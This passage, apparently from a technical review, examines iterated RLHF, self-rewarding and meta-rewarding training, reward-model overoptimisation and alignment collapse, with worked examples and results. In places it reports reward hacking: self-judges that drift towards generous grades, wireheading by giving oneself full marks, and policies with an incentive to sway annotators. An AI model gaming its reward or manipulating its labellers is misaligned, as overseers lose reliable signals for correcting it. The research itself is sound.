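In each round, a separate, fixed model writes new prompts, and the model in training writes four answers to each. The model in training then grades every answer three times on a five-point rubric, and the average becomes the answer's score. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt form a preference pair, unless their scores tie, and the model trains on these pairs with DPO. The updated model writes and grades the answers for the next round. Yuan and colleagues did this twice, with 3,964 pairs and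 then 6,942.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Average answer length | Judge's agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the initial fine-tuning | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| After one self-rewarding round | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| After two | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

The judge improved slightly even though the new data contained no examples of judging. The gain in win rate is harder to interpret because answers became 2.3 times as long, and these win rates, unlike Mutual-Taught's, aren't adjusted for length. The researchers' own blind comparisons on 50 prompts also favoured the later models, but people can favour long answers too. Accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues left open whether reward hacking can occur in their loop.

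### Training the judge on its own verdicts

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a third role, "meta-judge", to the model's roles as policy and judge. Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes seven answers to each prompt and grades each answer eleven times. For the answer whose grades vary most, it then compares the written judgements in pairs to decide which applies the rubric better. The judgements that do best and worst in these comparisons form a preference pair for training the model as a judge.

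The researchers also added a rule against long answers. Suppose the best answer to a prompt scores 4.8 and the worst 3.0. With a tolerance of 10% of that range, every answer above 4.62 counts as equally good, and the shortest of them becomes the preferred answer. The rejected answer is the longest of those with scores near the bottom. After the fourth round, answers averaged 2,003 characters with a tolerance of 40%, compared with 2,212 without the rule.

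The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Both methods use the length rule, but only Meta-Rewarding trains the judge.

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Meta-Rewarding | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Meta-Rewarding's lead was only 0.6 points after the third round, so most of its final advantage comes from a single round.

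The judge's grades drifted upwards. On answers from the original Llama model, the average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds, though the answers themselves were no better. The likely source is the meta-judge, which chose the judgement with the higher grade 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Each such choice trains the judge to grade more generously. When two judgements gave the same grade, the meta-judge also chose the first one more often, rising from 48% to 88% of the time. The researchers stopped training the judge after the second round and from then on trained only the answers.

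After four rounds, the judge agreed with GPT-4 on 57% of 170 test pairs, up from 51% at the start of the loop. The original Llama model agreed on 56%, and guessing would give 50%. The judge's agreement with human rankings rose at first and then declined.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a model's reward is the grade it gives itself. Such a model gets more reward by giving every answer full marks, even nonsense, than by grading honestly. Yuan and colleagues' loop is less vulnerable to this, because a judge that gives every answer full marks produces no preference pairs.

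### A guarantee of confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical explanation of these gains. They replace the written grade with the model's own log-probability:

r(x, y) = log π(y | x)

Substituting this into the earlier formula for the ideal policy gives

π_new(y | x) = π_old(y | x)^(1 + 1/β) / Z

Each round therefore raises the odds between any two answers to the power 1 + 1/β. (The paper's stated objective multiplies the KL penalty by 1/β, but its training loss matches the form used here.) Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and the only alternative 40%. With β = 1, each round squares the odds, so the first answer's probability rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds, whether the answer is true or false.

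The main theorem puts a limit on how often the final model is unsure of its own most likely answer. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which that answer has a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most

1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

n is the number of answer pairs per round, and T is the number of rounds. c is the smallest probability that any version of the model gives to its top answer on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top answer and the runner-up. The proof requires c and γ to be above zero and assumes that the class of models under consideration contains the ideal updated policy. The starting model enters through κ₀, the average of 1 divided by the probability of its top answer. A model that gives every top answer a probability of 1% has κ₀ = 100.

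Any number of extra rounds can at most halve the bound. This is because c is a minimum over all versions of the model, including the starting one, so κ₀ can't exceed 1/c and the κ₀ term is never larger than the fixed term beside it. Fu and colleagues stress that the κ₀ term shrinks exponentially with more rounds, so that a poor start stops mattering. But their formula for how many rounds remove the effect of the start, log(cκ₀)/log(1 + √(nc)), is always zero or negative.

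The bound is also very loose for answers of ordinary length. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. With γ and δ both at 0.1, the bound would fall below 100% only with more than about 14 trillion pairs per round.

None of this addresses a bias the model already has. Fu and colleagues describe their result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases, yet they say that the early rounds don't aim to match any outside preference. In the theorem, the starting model's lack of confidence fades, but its ranking of answers stays the same under ideal updates, so a false answer that starts out ranked first stays first and gains probability.

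A common trait can still become rarer. Suppose a model flatters the user in 70% of its answers, spread over 70 wordings at 1% each, and gives one plain answer the remaining 30% of the time. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the plain answer to 93%. Whether a trait spreads depends on whether the single most likely answer has it, not on how common it is overall.

The theory doesn't explain the longer answers in Yuan and colleagues' experiment either. It assumes answers of a fixed length, and if lengths could vary, log-probability would tend to favour short answers, because each extra token lowers it. A written grade can favour answers quite different from the ones the model is likely to write.

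Experiments with rewards based on a model's own confidence support the more pessimistic reading. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested several such rewards, including majority votes over a policy's own answers, which Liu compared with an outside panel. Performance rose and then fell with every method, and the timing depended largely on the starting model. Training helped if the model's confidence matched its correctness. Training on small, specialised datasets, however, avoided collapse even when all the model's initial preferences were wrong.

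### Sharing weights when tests supply the reward

In a self-rewarding loop, the policy shares its weights with the judge and takes its reward from it, so a failure could come from the shared weights or from the reward. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (Batjargal and Tomuro, 2026) keeps the shared weights but takes the reward from outside the model. The policy, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, writes Python programs and earns a reward for the share of unit tests each program passes, minus a penalty for crashes and other errors.

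A second phase of training reuses those programs. The model learns to pick the better of two programs and to repair a failing one, with repair counting twenty times as much. Both phases change the same adapter, a small set of added weights that makes up about 1% of the model, while the original weights stay frozen. A comparison run skipped the second phase and used only the unit tests. Both runs trained on 311 basic Python exercises. HumanEval, a separate set of 164 problems, tested whether any gains carried over.

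| Run | Round | Training pass rate | HumanEval, single attempt | KL divergence from original model | Trained tokens per sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 79.6% | – | – |
| Unit tests only | 4 | 64.9% | 81.6% | 0.0023 | about 180 |
| Unit tests only | 5 | 67.2% | 79.6% | 0.0024 | about 180 |
| With judging and repair | 1 | 59.3% | 79.9% | 0.0003 | 185 |
| With judging and repair | 5 | 65.7% | 77.1% | 0.0822 | 95 |
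| With judging and repair | 6 | 69.6% | 77.4% | 0.0957 | 86 |

With the second phase, the training pass rate rose by ten points while the HumanEval score fell by 2.4. By round 5 the model had moved about 34 times as far from the original as in the comparison run, despite a stronger KL penalty. The comparison run did slightly better even on the training problems.

The drop on HumanEval was about four problems in a single training run, so chance could explain it. Batjargal and Tomuro rely more on the KL divergence and the shorter outputs, which changed far more. They suspect that the extra tasks pulled the adapter away from ordinary code writing, since a comparison needs a one-token answer and a repair starts from a different kind of prompt.

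The experiment can't isolate that cause. The second phase added training steps that the comparison run didn't get. When none of the model's programs passed, the repair task used the dataset's own solution as its target, and imitating those solutions could by itself have shortened the outputs. The model also didn't get better at repair, fixing 3 of 36 failing programs at the end, compared with 4 of 34 before training.

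### Shared weights that brought gains

Batjargal and Tomuro adapted their method from one that had worked well in mathematics. *SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) checks a model's final answers against known ones and trains the model on the results. It then reuses the checked answers to train the same model to judge one answer, compare two and correct a wrong one.

For Qwen2.5-7B, SPARK raised average accuracy on six mathematics and science benchmarks from 51.2% to 56.6%, while training on the check alone raised it to 51.8%. About 70% of SPARK's gain comes from two small competition sets, where it amounts to roughly eight more problems solved. The gain in judging is more convincing. SPARK raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 49.5% to 58.8%, even though all the judging exercises were about mathematics. Training on the check alone lowered it slightly.

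SPARK also lets the model review and correct its answers at test time, which accounts for some of its lead. A version of SPARK that handles images averaged 58.8% on mathematics, while a model trained on the check alone averaged 55.2%, or 56.6% when it also reviewed its answers. The SPARK model also gained an average of 1.5 points across eight general benchmarks, with no sign of the narrowing that Batjargal and Tomuro saw.

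URPO goes further by using the model's own scores as rewards on open-ended prompts. Lu and colleagues combine these prompts with two kinds of outside data. On mathematics and code, a program checks the answers. On preference data from people and other models, the model scores several answers and receives a reward equal to the Kendall correlation between its ranking and the reference ranking. Lu and colleagues add the open-ended prompts only after 100 steps of training on the outside data. The model then writes eight answers to each open-ended prompt, scores them side by side and trains on those scores.

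Without using a KL penalty, URPO raised the AlpacaEval score from 42.2 to 44.8 and average mathematics accuracy from 32.7% to 35.7%, compared with training against a separate reward model. It needed a capable starting model. Reinforcement learning on the standard Llama 3.1 8B collapsed, so Lu and colleagues switched to a version with extra training in reasoning.

They also report that the shared model became a better judge than the separate one, scoring 85.2% against 83.6% on RewardBench. But the 85.2% comes from a training mix without open-ended prompts, so that model never trained on its own scores, and it reached only 31.4 on AlpacaEval. A mix of preference data and self-scored prompts, without mathematics or code, scored 84.7% on RewardBench, which suggests that self-scoring did little harm to the model's judging. Training without preference data produced a weak judge, at 62%, though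 this was still better than the untrained model's 57%.

### Which failures come from judging oneself?

The clearest test is in Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026). A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered GSM8K problems without writing out its reasoning, judged its own answers, and trained with DPO to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou compared the answers with known solutions that the judge never saw. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded matches with the known solutions, the judge's acceptance rate didn't inflate and accuracy rose by about 3 points. The policy and judge shared weights in both cases, so the inflation came from the self-assigned reward.

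A separate judge would have caught only some of these errors. After training, a Llama model accepted 57% of the policy's wrong answers and a Gemma model accepted 92%, both more than before. Making the original model commit to its own solution before using the answer it had to judge cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1.2%, without any change to its weights.

This remedy only works if the judge can solve the problem. The judge could do so here because Zhou had held the policy's accuracy down by suppressing its reasoning. When the policy could reason, it was right 84% of the time before self-training, and afterwards the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and true accuracy was only about 9 points. The remedy also requires a single answer for the judge to commit to, which essays and advice don't have.

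The rising grades in Meta-Rewarding also come from self-judgement, since only the model's own comparisons trained its judge. Longer answers are a more general problem, because separate reward models often favour length too. After one round, the length-adjusted win rate was 24.6% with a separate 34-billion-parameter reward model, compared with 27.9% with the self-judge.

Self-judgement can't explain the drift in the code experiment, because unit tests supplied the reward. Training one adapter on several different tasks is a more likely cause, but SPARK and URPO did something similar and improved, so sharing weights isn't enough to cause the problem. Batjargal and Tomuro suggest using a separate adapter for judging and repair. This would test the explanation directly if both versions were trained for the same number of steps.

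## Four rounds of retraining in a simulation with a known true reward

In a self-rewarding loop, it is hard to tell whether a failure comes from repeating the training or from the quality of the labels. To isolate the effect of repetition, researchers need new labels in every round from a source that is correct by definition. Wolf and colleagues built a simulation with such a source and ran four rounds of iterated RLHF, varying what each round kept from the rounds before.

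### The simulation

The policy was a 410-million-parameter model from Pythia, a family of small open language models. Wolf and colleagues first fine-tuned it on example answers from AlpacaFarm, a collection of 52,000 instructions for simulating RLHF. The reward models had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labeled the better answer in each pair, and its scores counted as the true reward.

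Much of this set-up comes from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which studied a single round. The paper also explains why the gold model is so much larger than the reward model. Human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully, so the gold model should be too complex for the smaller model to copy.

In each round, the gold model labelled answers to 1,000 prompts. The reward model trained on the labels for five passes, and the policy then trained against it for 6,000 steps of PPO. Every 300 steps, Wolf and colleagues used both the gold model and the reward model to score the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen prompts. They ran each arrangement with eight random seeds, except for one that they could run with only four.

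The KL penalty was very weak. With β at 0.0001, a policy at a KL divergence of 200 from its starting point loses only 0.02 points of reward. The penalty therefore did almost nothing to stop the policies from exploiting the reward model, and any protection had to come from the retraining.

Wolf and colleagues varied three choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Labels for training the new reward model | the latest round's; a sample drawn equally from all rounds; all of them |
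| Score that the policy maximises | the newest reward model's; the mean over all rounds' models; the lowest of their scores; the score of one model with averaged weights |
| Policy's starting point | the original fine-tuned model; the last round's final policy; a blend of the last round's first and final policies |

### Errors shrank, and so did the gains

The best setup kept all the labels and reset the policy to the original model each round. With this setup, the gap between the reward model's average score and the gold score narrowed over the rounds. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the policy's KL passed about 200, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at high KL. Improvements levelled off after about three rounds, and some of the gap remained.

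*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* predicted that iterated RLHF would reduce "extremal Goodhart" but not "regressional Goodhart". In extremal Goodhart, the reward model fails on answers unlike any it has trained on, and new labels on such answers can correct the error. In regressional Goodhart, a high score partly reflects luck. If quality and the reward model's random error vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better than average. The levelling off fits the paper's prediction, but it would also occur if a 70-million-parameter model had reached the limit of what it could learn.

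Further rounds also aren't guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if developers can train a policy against it, retrain it on that policy's answers and get the same reward model back. Repeated retraining converges on a stable model under the conditions of an existing theorem. One condition is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers, and PPO doesn't generally meet it.

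### Comparing whole distributions of scores

Average scores can hide the errors that matter most, because policy training seeks out the answers with the highest scores. Two reward models may agree on average and still differ a lot at the top. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of scores. They first rescaled each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, since adding a constant or multiplying by a positive one doesn't change which policy is better. They then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

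MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are scores from one model, b and b′ are scores from the other, and k measures how close two scores are. It equals 1 when the scores are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The MMD is zero if the two distributions match.

For example, suppose the gold model scores half of all answers at −1 and half at +1, while the reward model scores three quarters at −0.58 and one quarter at +1.73. Both sets of scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With k(u, v) = exp(−(u − v)²/2), MMD² is about 0.12, which reflects the reward model's unusually high top scores.

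The MMD between the reward model and the gold model fell early in policy training and rose again at high KL. This happened in every round, most rapidly in the first. So even in later rounds, a policy trained for long enough reached answers on which the reward model was less reliable.

MMD compares two collections of scores without matching them answer by answer, so it can't show whether the reward model and the gold model score the same answers highly. In the example, MMD² is 0.12 whether the reward model's top-scoring quarter contains the answers that the gold model scores highest or ones that it scores low. A low MMD also didn't identify the best choice of training labels. Training the reward model on only the latest labels kept the MMD low throughout the fourth round, but keeping all the labels led to higher gold scores.

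### Which labels to keep

Keeping every round's labels gave the best policies, most clearly at KL values between 50 and 200. The ranking was already visible in the second round. Sampling equally from all rounds did slightly better than using only the latest labels, and ensuring the sample covered every prompt exactly once changed little.

These comparisons help separate three possible benefits of retraining. Training the reward model on only the latest labels still did much better than the first round, so new labels on the current policy's answers help even when the total stays the same. Mixing in older labels without increasing the total helps a little more. The rest of the advantage of keeping all the labels probably comes from having more of them, four times as many by the fourth round. Wolf and colleagues give the same explanation.

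There is a theoretical case for preferring recent labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that if a reward model is too simple to match human judgement everywhere, even unlimited labels on an old policy's answers won't make it as accurate as possible on the current policy's. Their remedy needs no new labels. It multiplies the loss on each old preference pair by

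w = [π(winner | x) / π_old(winner | x)] × [π(loser | x) / π_old(loser | x)]

If the current policy is three times as likely as the old one to write the winner and half as likely to write the loser, the pair counts 1.5 times. This weighting improved on standard PPO training in summarisation and chat. But the weights become extreme when the policy has moved far from the old one, and they add no information about kinds of answer missing from the old data. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, the new labels supplied that information, and the benefit of more data evidently outweighed the harm from fitting some outdated answers.

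### Why averaging reward models added little

Training on every label takes more compute each round, so Wolf and colleagues instead tried combining reward models that had each been trained on one round's labels. For models with 70 million parameters, neither averaging scores nor averaging weights did much better than using the newest reward model alone, and neither matched a single model trained on all the labels. Averaging scores also required running every model on every answer.

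The reason is probably that these models differ from one another in a less useful way than those in the ensembles discussed earlier. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models were all trained on the same data, so averaging could cancel some of their random errors. Reward models from successive rounds were trained on different policies' answers, and an older one's training data may contain no examples of the patterns that the current policy is exploiting.

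Suppose the first three models each give a worthless phrase a bonus of 2 points, and only the fourth has learned to give it none. The average bonus is 1.5, so averaging brings back most of an error that retraining had corrected. Averaging helps if the fourth model has instead forgotten an earlier correction. If only the fourth model gives the phrase 2 points, the average is 0.5. When both kinds of error are present, the gains and losses can largely cancel. A model trained on all the labels avoids this trade-off because it can learn each correction from the relevant round's labels.

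Taking the lowest score would remove the bonus in both cases, but a single model's error could then give a good answer a low reward. If three models give an answer 6 points and an old one wrongly gives it 1, the policy receives only 1.

With the larger, 160-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score improved more than the other methods did, and by the fourth round both came close to the results of keeping all the labels. A plausible explanation is that larger models score unfamiliar answers more accurately, so the older members do less harm. Wolf and colleagues tested only these two sizes, both tiny by current standards, so it isn't clear whether the advantage of keeping all the labels would disappear with much larger models.

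### Where the policy starts

Resetting to the original model was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised in the first two rounds and never recovered, and their mean gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Policies that were reset stayed above zero even at high KL, although zero is an arbitrary point on a reward scale. When Wolf and colleagues reset the policy and sampled the labels in the same way, the results improved every round.

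They attribute the failure to a loss of entropy, or variety, in the policy's answers. PPO learns by comparing the rewards of different answers, so if a policy writes nearly the same answer every time, even an accurate reward model gives it little to learn from. The loss of variety probably made the new preference pairs less informative too. Because each policy also wrote the answers used to train its next reward model, the two sets of runs differed in their reward models' training data as well as their starting point.

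The third option was a compromise. If θ stands for a policy's weights, the starting point for round k was

θ_start(k) = (1 − η) × θ_start(k − 1) + η × θ_end(k − 1)

With η = 0.5, each round starts halfway between the previous round's initial and final policies. Setting η to 1 gives full continuation. The blended policies improved from round to round on average, but runs that had badly overoptimised still didn't recover. Larger reward models helped the blended policies considerably. Wolf and colleagues suspect that blending could match or beat resets after more rounds, but four rounds were too few to test this.

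Another drawback of resets is that the policy has to relearn everything from the same starting point, although the labels and the reward model carry over. Two later studies suggest that continuing to train the same policy can work under other conditions.

Asghari and colleagues continued from the latest policy and updated both models so often that the reward model never fell far behind. Earlier versions of this approach improved and then collapsed. The fix was to add a small positive number ε to the signal for each answer:

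signal = P(answer beats the other) − 1/2 + ε

Without ε, training discourages the losing answer exactly as strongly as it encourages the winner. Adding ε makes training slightly favour the policy's own answers overall. This change prevented the collapse without a lower learning rate, whereas lowering the learning rate had only delayed it.

The other study, *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), replaced the reward model partway through training. Six policies, each with 1.7 billion parameters, first trained for 600 steps and learned to exploit the original reward model. The researchers then continued training them against edited copies of that model, which gave more or less credit for features such as headers, lists and closing summaries.

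After 200 more steps, the analysed features had changed in the direction the researchers predicted in all 20 cases with a consistent forecast. These policies could still respond to a changed reward, unlike the collapsed ones in Wolf and colleagues' simulation. But two of the eight edits, which rewarded summaries more and headers less, made answers grow out of control, with 48% and 30% of answers hitting the length limit. The researchers excluded these two edits from the forecast analysis.

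### A labeller that cannot be wrong

The most important limit of the simulation is that the same gold model provides both the labels and the true reward. If the gold model scores long answers too highly, its labels teach the reward model to prefer length, the policy writes longer answers, and the gold score rises. This would count as an improvement in the experiment. If people had supplied the labels, the same process would pass their bias into the reward model and the policy, and more rounds could reproduce that bias more faithfully.

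The gold model also scores answers by the same standard every round, however far the policy has moved. This makes it more consistent than human annotators, who get tired, change their minds and may be impressed by a style that the policy has learned. The narrowing gap therefore shows that a reward model can get closer to its labeller over repeated rounds, but the design can't show whether a bias in the labeller would be amplified.

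The results are specific to this set-up, even with a perfect labeller. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes mathematically how retraining can reinforce a reward model's errors.

### Would larger models behave the same way?

No later study appears to have repeated Wolf and colleagues' comparison of the three choices with larger models. The closest is a baseline in which Asghari and colleagues reset a 9-billion-parameter policy and its reward model after every 25,600 labels, then trained both again on all the labels collected so far. They report that this works better than labelling only the starting policy's answers, and that shorter rounds help more. This supports the basic recipe with a policy about 22 times larger. But they kept the best saved version of the policy from each round, so the results don't show how badly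 it would have overoptimised with further training. They also didn't test the recipe's parts separately.

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) ran the recipe for five rounds with a 7-billion-parameter policy, but they studied what happens when a policy's better answers are also biased.

Larger models may also need less protection when the KL penalty is stronger. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters against fixed reward models of similar size, with β set to 0.005. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in the reward model's score had no matching gain in gold score, yet the gold score levelled off instead of collapsing. Wang, Du and colleagues attribute this plateau to the penalty. In an exploratory run with β at 0.001, the gold score fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with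 at most 0.007 when β was 0.01 or higher. The reward scales in the two studies differ, so their β values aren't directly comparable, but the collapse that Wolf and colleagues saw in the first round may be largely due to their very weak penalty. With a stronger penalty, continuing from the last policy might be less risky, and resets might offer a smaller advantage.

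## A mathematical account of how retraining can reinforce errors

Wolf and colleagues found that retraining narrowed the gap between the reward model's score and the true reward, but Gauthier and colleagues argue that it can also make a reward model's errors worse. In what they call alignment collapse, the policy finds answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining the reward model on those answers strengthens its errors. They argue that this happens because ordinary policy training leaves out part of the gradient it needs, the part that accounts for how the policy's answers affect the next reward model.

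### A game in which the policy moves first

Let θ stand for the policy's weights and φ for the reward model's weights. Two functions describe the loop:

J(θ, φ) = average reward of the policy's answers − β × KL divergence

L(θ, φ) = average loss of the reward model on the policy's labelled answers

The loss depends on θ because the policy writes the answers that the reward model trains on. Suppose developers retrain the reward model until its loss is as low as possible, and call the resulting weights φ*(θ). The policy's score after retraining is then

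F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ))

This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower makes its best reply. Here the policy is the leader and the reward model is the follower. Some earlier analyses of RLHF made the reward model the leader, but Gauthier and colleagues consider the policy the natural leader because the reward model is retrained on the policy's outputs.

### The two parts of the gradient

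A small change in θ affects F in two ways. It changes which answers the policy writes, and it changes the reward model, which now retrains on different answers. By the chain rule,

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + ∂J/∂φ × dφ*/dθ

The first term is the usual policy gradient. Gauthier and colleagues call the second term the parameter-steering gradient. Its first factor, ∂J/∂φ, is easy to compute and measures how much the average score changes when the reward model's weights change.

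The other factor, dφ*/dθ, takes one more step. A fully trained reward model is at the bottom of its loss, so ∂L/∂φ = 0. This stays true as θ changes and the reward model retrains, so the total change in ∂L/∂φ must also be zero:

∂²L/∂φ² × dφ*/dθ + ∂²L/∂φ∂θ = 0

Solving for the unknown factor gives

dφ*/dθ = −[∂²L/∂φ²]⁻¹ × ∂²L/∂φ∂θ

If θ and φ were single numbers, with a second derivative of 4 and a mixed derivative of −2, the result would be 0.5, so increasing θ by 0.1 would increase the retrained weight by 0.05.

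PPO and similar algorithms compute only the first term, because they treat the reward model as fixed while the policy trains. Computing the second term exactly would also be impractical, because it requires inverting the matrix of second derivatives, which has 10¹⁸ entries for a reward model with a billion weights.

### A correct score with the wrong slope

A simplified version of the paper's linear experiment shows what the missing term does. Let an "answer" be a single number y, with true utility

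U(y) = 10 × exp(−0.3(y − 3)²)

The best answer is y = 3, with a utility of 10. The reward model can only fit a straight line through zero, r = wy, and the policy maximizes r − 0.1y², where the 0.1y² term replaces a KL penalty.

After retraining on the policy's current answer, w = U(y)/y, so the reward model scores that answer correctly. The ordinary policy gradient is w − 0.2y. At the best answer this is 3.33 − 0.6, which is positive, so training keeps increasing y until about 4.67, where the reward and the true utility are both 4.35. The reward model scored every answer the policy gave along the way correctly, but its slope was wrong because it predicted that a larger y would always be better.

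Now add the steering term:

y × dw/dy = y × [U′(y)/y − U(y)/y²] = U′(y) − w

The full gradient is (w − 0.2y) + (U′(y) − w) = U′(y) − 0.2y, so the true slope U′ replaces the wrong slope w. The policy now stops at about y = 2.90, where the utility is 9.97.

In this example the error persists after retraining, and with more than one feature it can grow. Suppose the reward model gives a useful feature a weight of 1 and a worthless one a weight of 0.1, and the policy writes an answer with 2 units of the first and 0.2 of the second. The score is 2.02. If the true utility is 4, the reward model has underrated the answer, and a training step on the squared error (with a learning rate of 0.1) raises the weights to about 1.40 and 0.14. The worthless feature's weight rises by about 40% because the feature appeared alongside the useful one.

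Gauthier and colleagues prove that this goes on indefinitely in an idealised linear loop. The policy always moves in the direction the reward model currently favours, so retraining never provides evidence about any other direction, and the ratio between the weights never changes. The policy also ends up past the best point in that direction, as in the one-number example.

### Influence functions and the effective reward

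For a real policy with many possible answers, the steering term is easier to understand one answer at a time. An influence function, a tool from statistics, estimates how a model's trained weights would change if one training example counted slightly more:

I(x, y) = −[∂²L/∂φ²]⁻¹ × ∇ℓ(x, y)

Here ℓ(x, y) is the loss on that example and ∇ℓ is its gradient with respect to the reward model's weights. Gauthier and colleagues show that the whole steering term has the form of an ordinary policy gradient in which each answer earns some extra reward. Adding that to the usual reward gives what they call the effective reward:

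r_eff(x, y) = r(x, y) + ḡ · I(x, y)

ḡ is the gradient of the reward model's score, averaged over the policy's answers. The dot product estimates how the average score of all those answers would change if the reward model gave this one more weight in training. If an answer scores 6 and extra weight on it would lower the average score at a rate of 0.5, its effective reward is 5.5.

When the labels are accurate, the second term is usually negative for an overrated answer, because training the reward model on that answer lowers its score and the scores of similar answers. But the term measures scores rather than quality, so an answer also gets a bonus if training on it leads the reward model to overrate the policy's other answers.

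*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this danger in general. In its example, a child chooses between two careers by asking one parent, and banking brings a reward of 10 while medicine brings 1. If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who wants the most reward asks the mother and learns nothing about which career is right. The paper calls this process riggable because the learner's actions change the reward function it can expect to end up with. A policy trained on the exact effective reward has a similar incentive if its answers can sway the annotators, or if training on one answer raises the scores of unrelated bad ones.

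### Foresighted policy optimisation

The proposed correction, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds the steering term to the policy's reward, multiplied by a strength γ. To make it affordable, Gauthier and colleagues replace the matrix of second derivatives with the identity matrix and use the reward model's current weights instead of its fully retrained ones. They also count only the effect of training on an answer on that same answer's score, which removes the incentive to raise the scores of other answers. With a squared-error loss, the corrected reward is

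r − γ(r − U)‖∇r‖²

‖∇r‖² is the squared length of the score's gradient with respect to the reward model's weights. It measures how far one training step on an answer would move that answer's score. Here is an invented example with γ = 0.1 and ‖∇r‖² = 2:

| Answer | Reward r | True utility U | Correction | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrated | 8.0 | 5.0 | −0.6 | 7.4 |
| Underrated | 7.5 | 8.0 | +0.1 | 7.6 |

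The ranking flips, and the better answer now comes first.

If k = γ‖∇r‖², the corrected reward can also be written as the weighted average (1 − k)r + kU. In the table, k is 0.2, so the corrected reward is 80% reward model and 20% true utility. This version of FPO therefore works by giving the policy some information about U, which the reward model is supposed to estimate and which developers don't have in practice.

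The paper therefore also tests a version that leaves out (r − U) and subtracts γ‖∇r‖² from every answer's reward. In the example, both answers lose 0.2 and the overrated one stays ahead, 7.8 to 7.3. This version can help only if overrated answers tend to have larger gradients than good ones.

### Simulations with a known true utility

In the linear experiment, an answer is a list of 50 numbers, and the best answer has a 2 in each of the first three places and zeros elsewhere. The policy trained in the ordinary way kept moving further into worthless dimensions, and its true utility fell. The policy trained with FPO converged to the best answer.

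The experiment's settings make this result less impressive than it seems. For a linear reward model, ‖∇r‖² is the squared length of the answer, which is 12 at the best answer. With γ set to 0.1, k is 1.2 there. Near the best answer, the policy therefore trains on the true utility with a weight of about 1.2 and slightly against the reward model, which has a weight of about −0.2.

The version without U subtracts 0.1 times the squared length of the answer, which exactly doubles the existing penalty. In the one-number example, this raises the final utility from 4.35 to 6.82, but a stronger KL penalty would have the same effect. Gauthier and colleagues also saw a gain from this version, and they attribute its failure to reach the best answer to the limited capacity of a linear reward model.

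The other simulation replaces the straight line with a small neural network (two layers of 32 units). Answers are lists of ten numbers, and training alternates between the policy and the reward model for 4,000 iterations. Under ordinary training, the policy first approached the best answer and then drifted away from it. With FPO and access to U, it converged to the best answer, and its average over five random seeds was also higher. FPO without U helped less but still beat ordinary training.

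Unlike a straight line, a network can represent a peak, so limited capacity is a weaker explanation for the drift here. The reward model's training data may matter more. Its buffer holds only the latest 50 examples and gains five per iteration, so each example is dropped after ten iterations. Once the policy has moved past the best answer, the reward model soon has no data left showing that the earlier answers were better. The policy also explores less over time, until its answers vary by only about 0.001. Fifty examples that close together can establish the score at one point but carry little information about the slope, which is what the reward model gets wrong in the one-number example. Developers who keep old labels, as in the four-round simulation, would have more evidence about the slope.

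### The language-model experiment

Gauthier and colleagues also tried FPO on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. In each of 500 iterations, the policy generated eight short answers to one prompt and trained to imitate the one with the highest reward, or the highest corrected reward under FPO. The reward model then trained on that answer paired with a reference answer from a frozen copy of the original Llama model.

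The frozen copy also supplied the "true preferences", which favored the answer whose tokens had the higher average log-probability under that copy. For preference pairs, FPO replaces r − U with the reward model's overconfidence. This is the predicted probability that an answer beats the reference, minus the true probability. If the predicted probability is 0.9 and the true probability is 0.6, the overconfidence is 0.3.

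A second version of FPO estimates the overconfidence without true preferences, though both versions still train the reward model on the labels. If the reward model's last update reduced an answer's lead over the reference, this version treats the answer as overrated. The estimate had the right sign for 92.7% of candidate answers.

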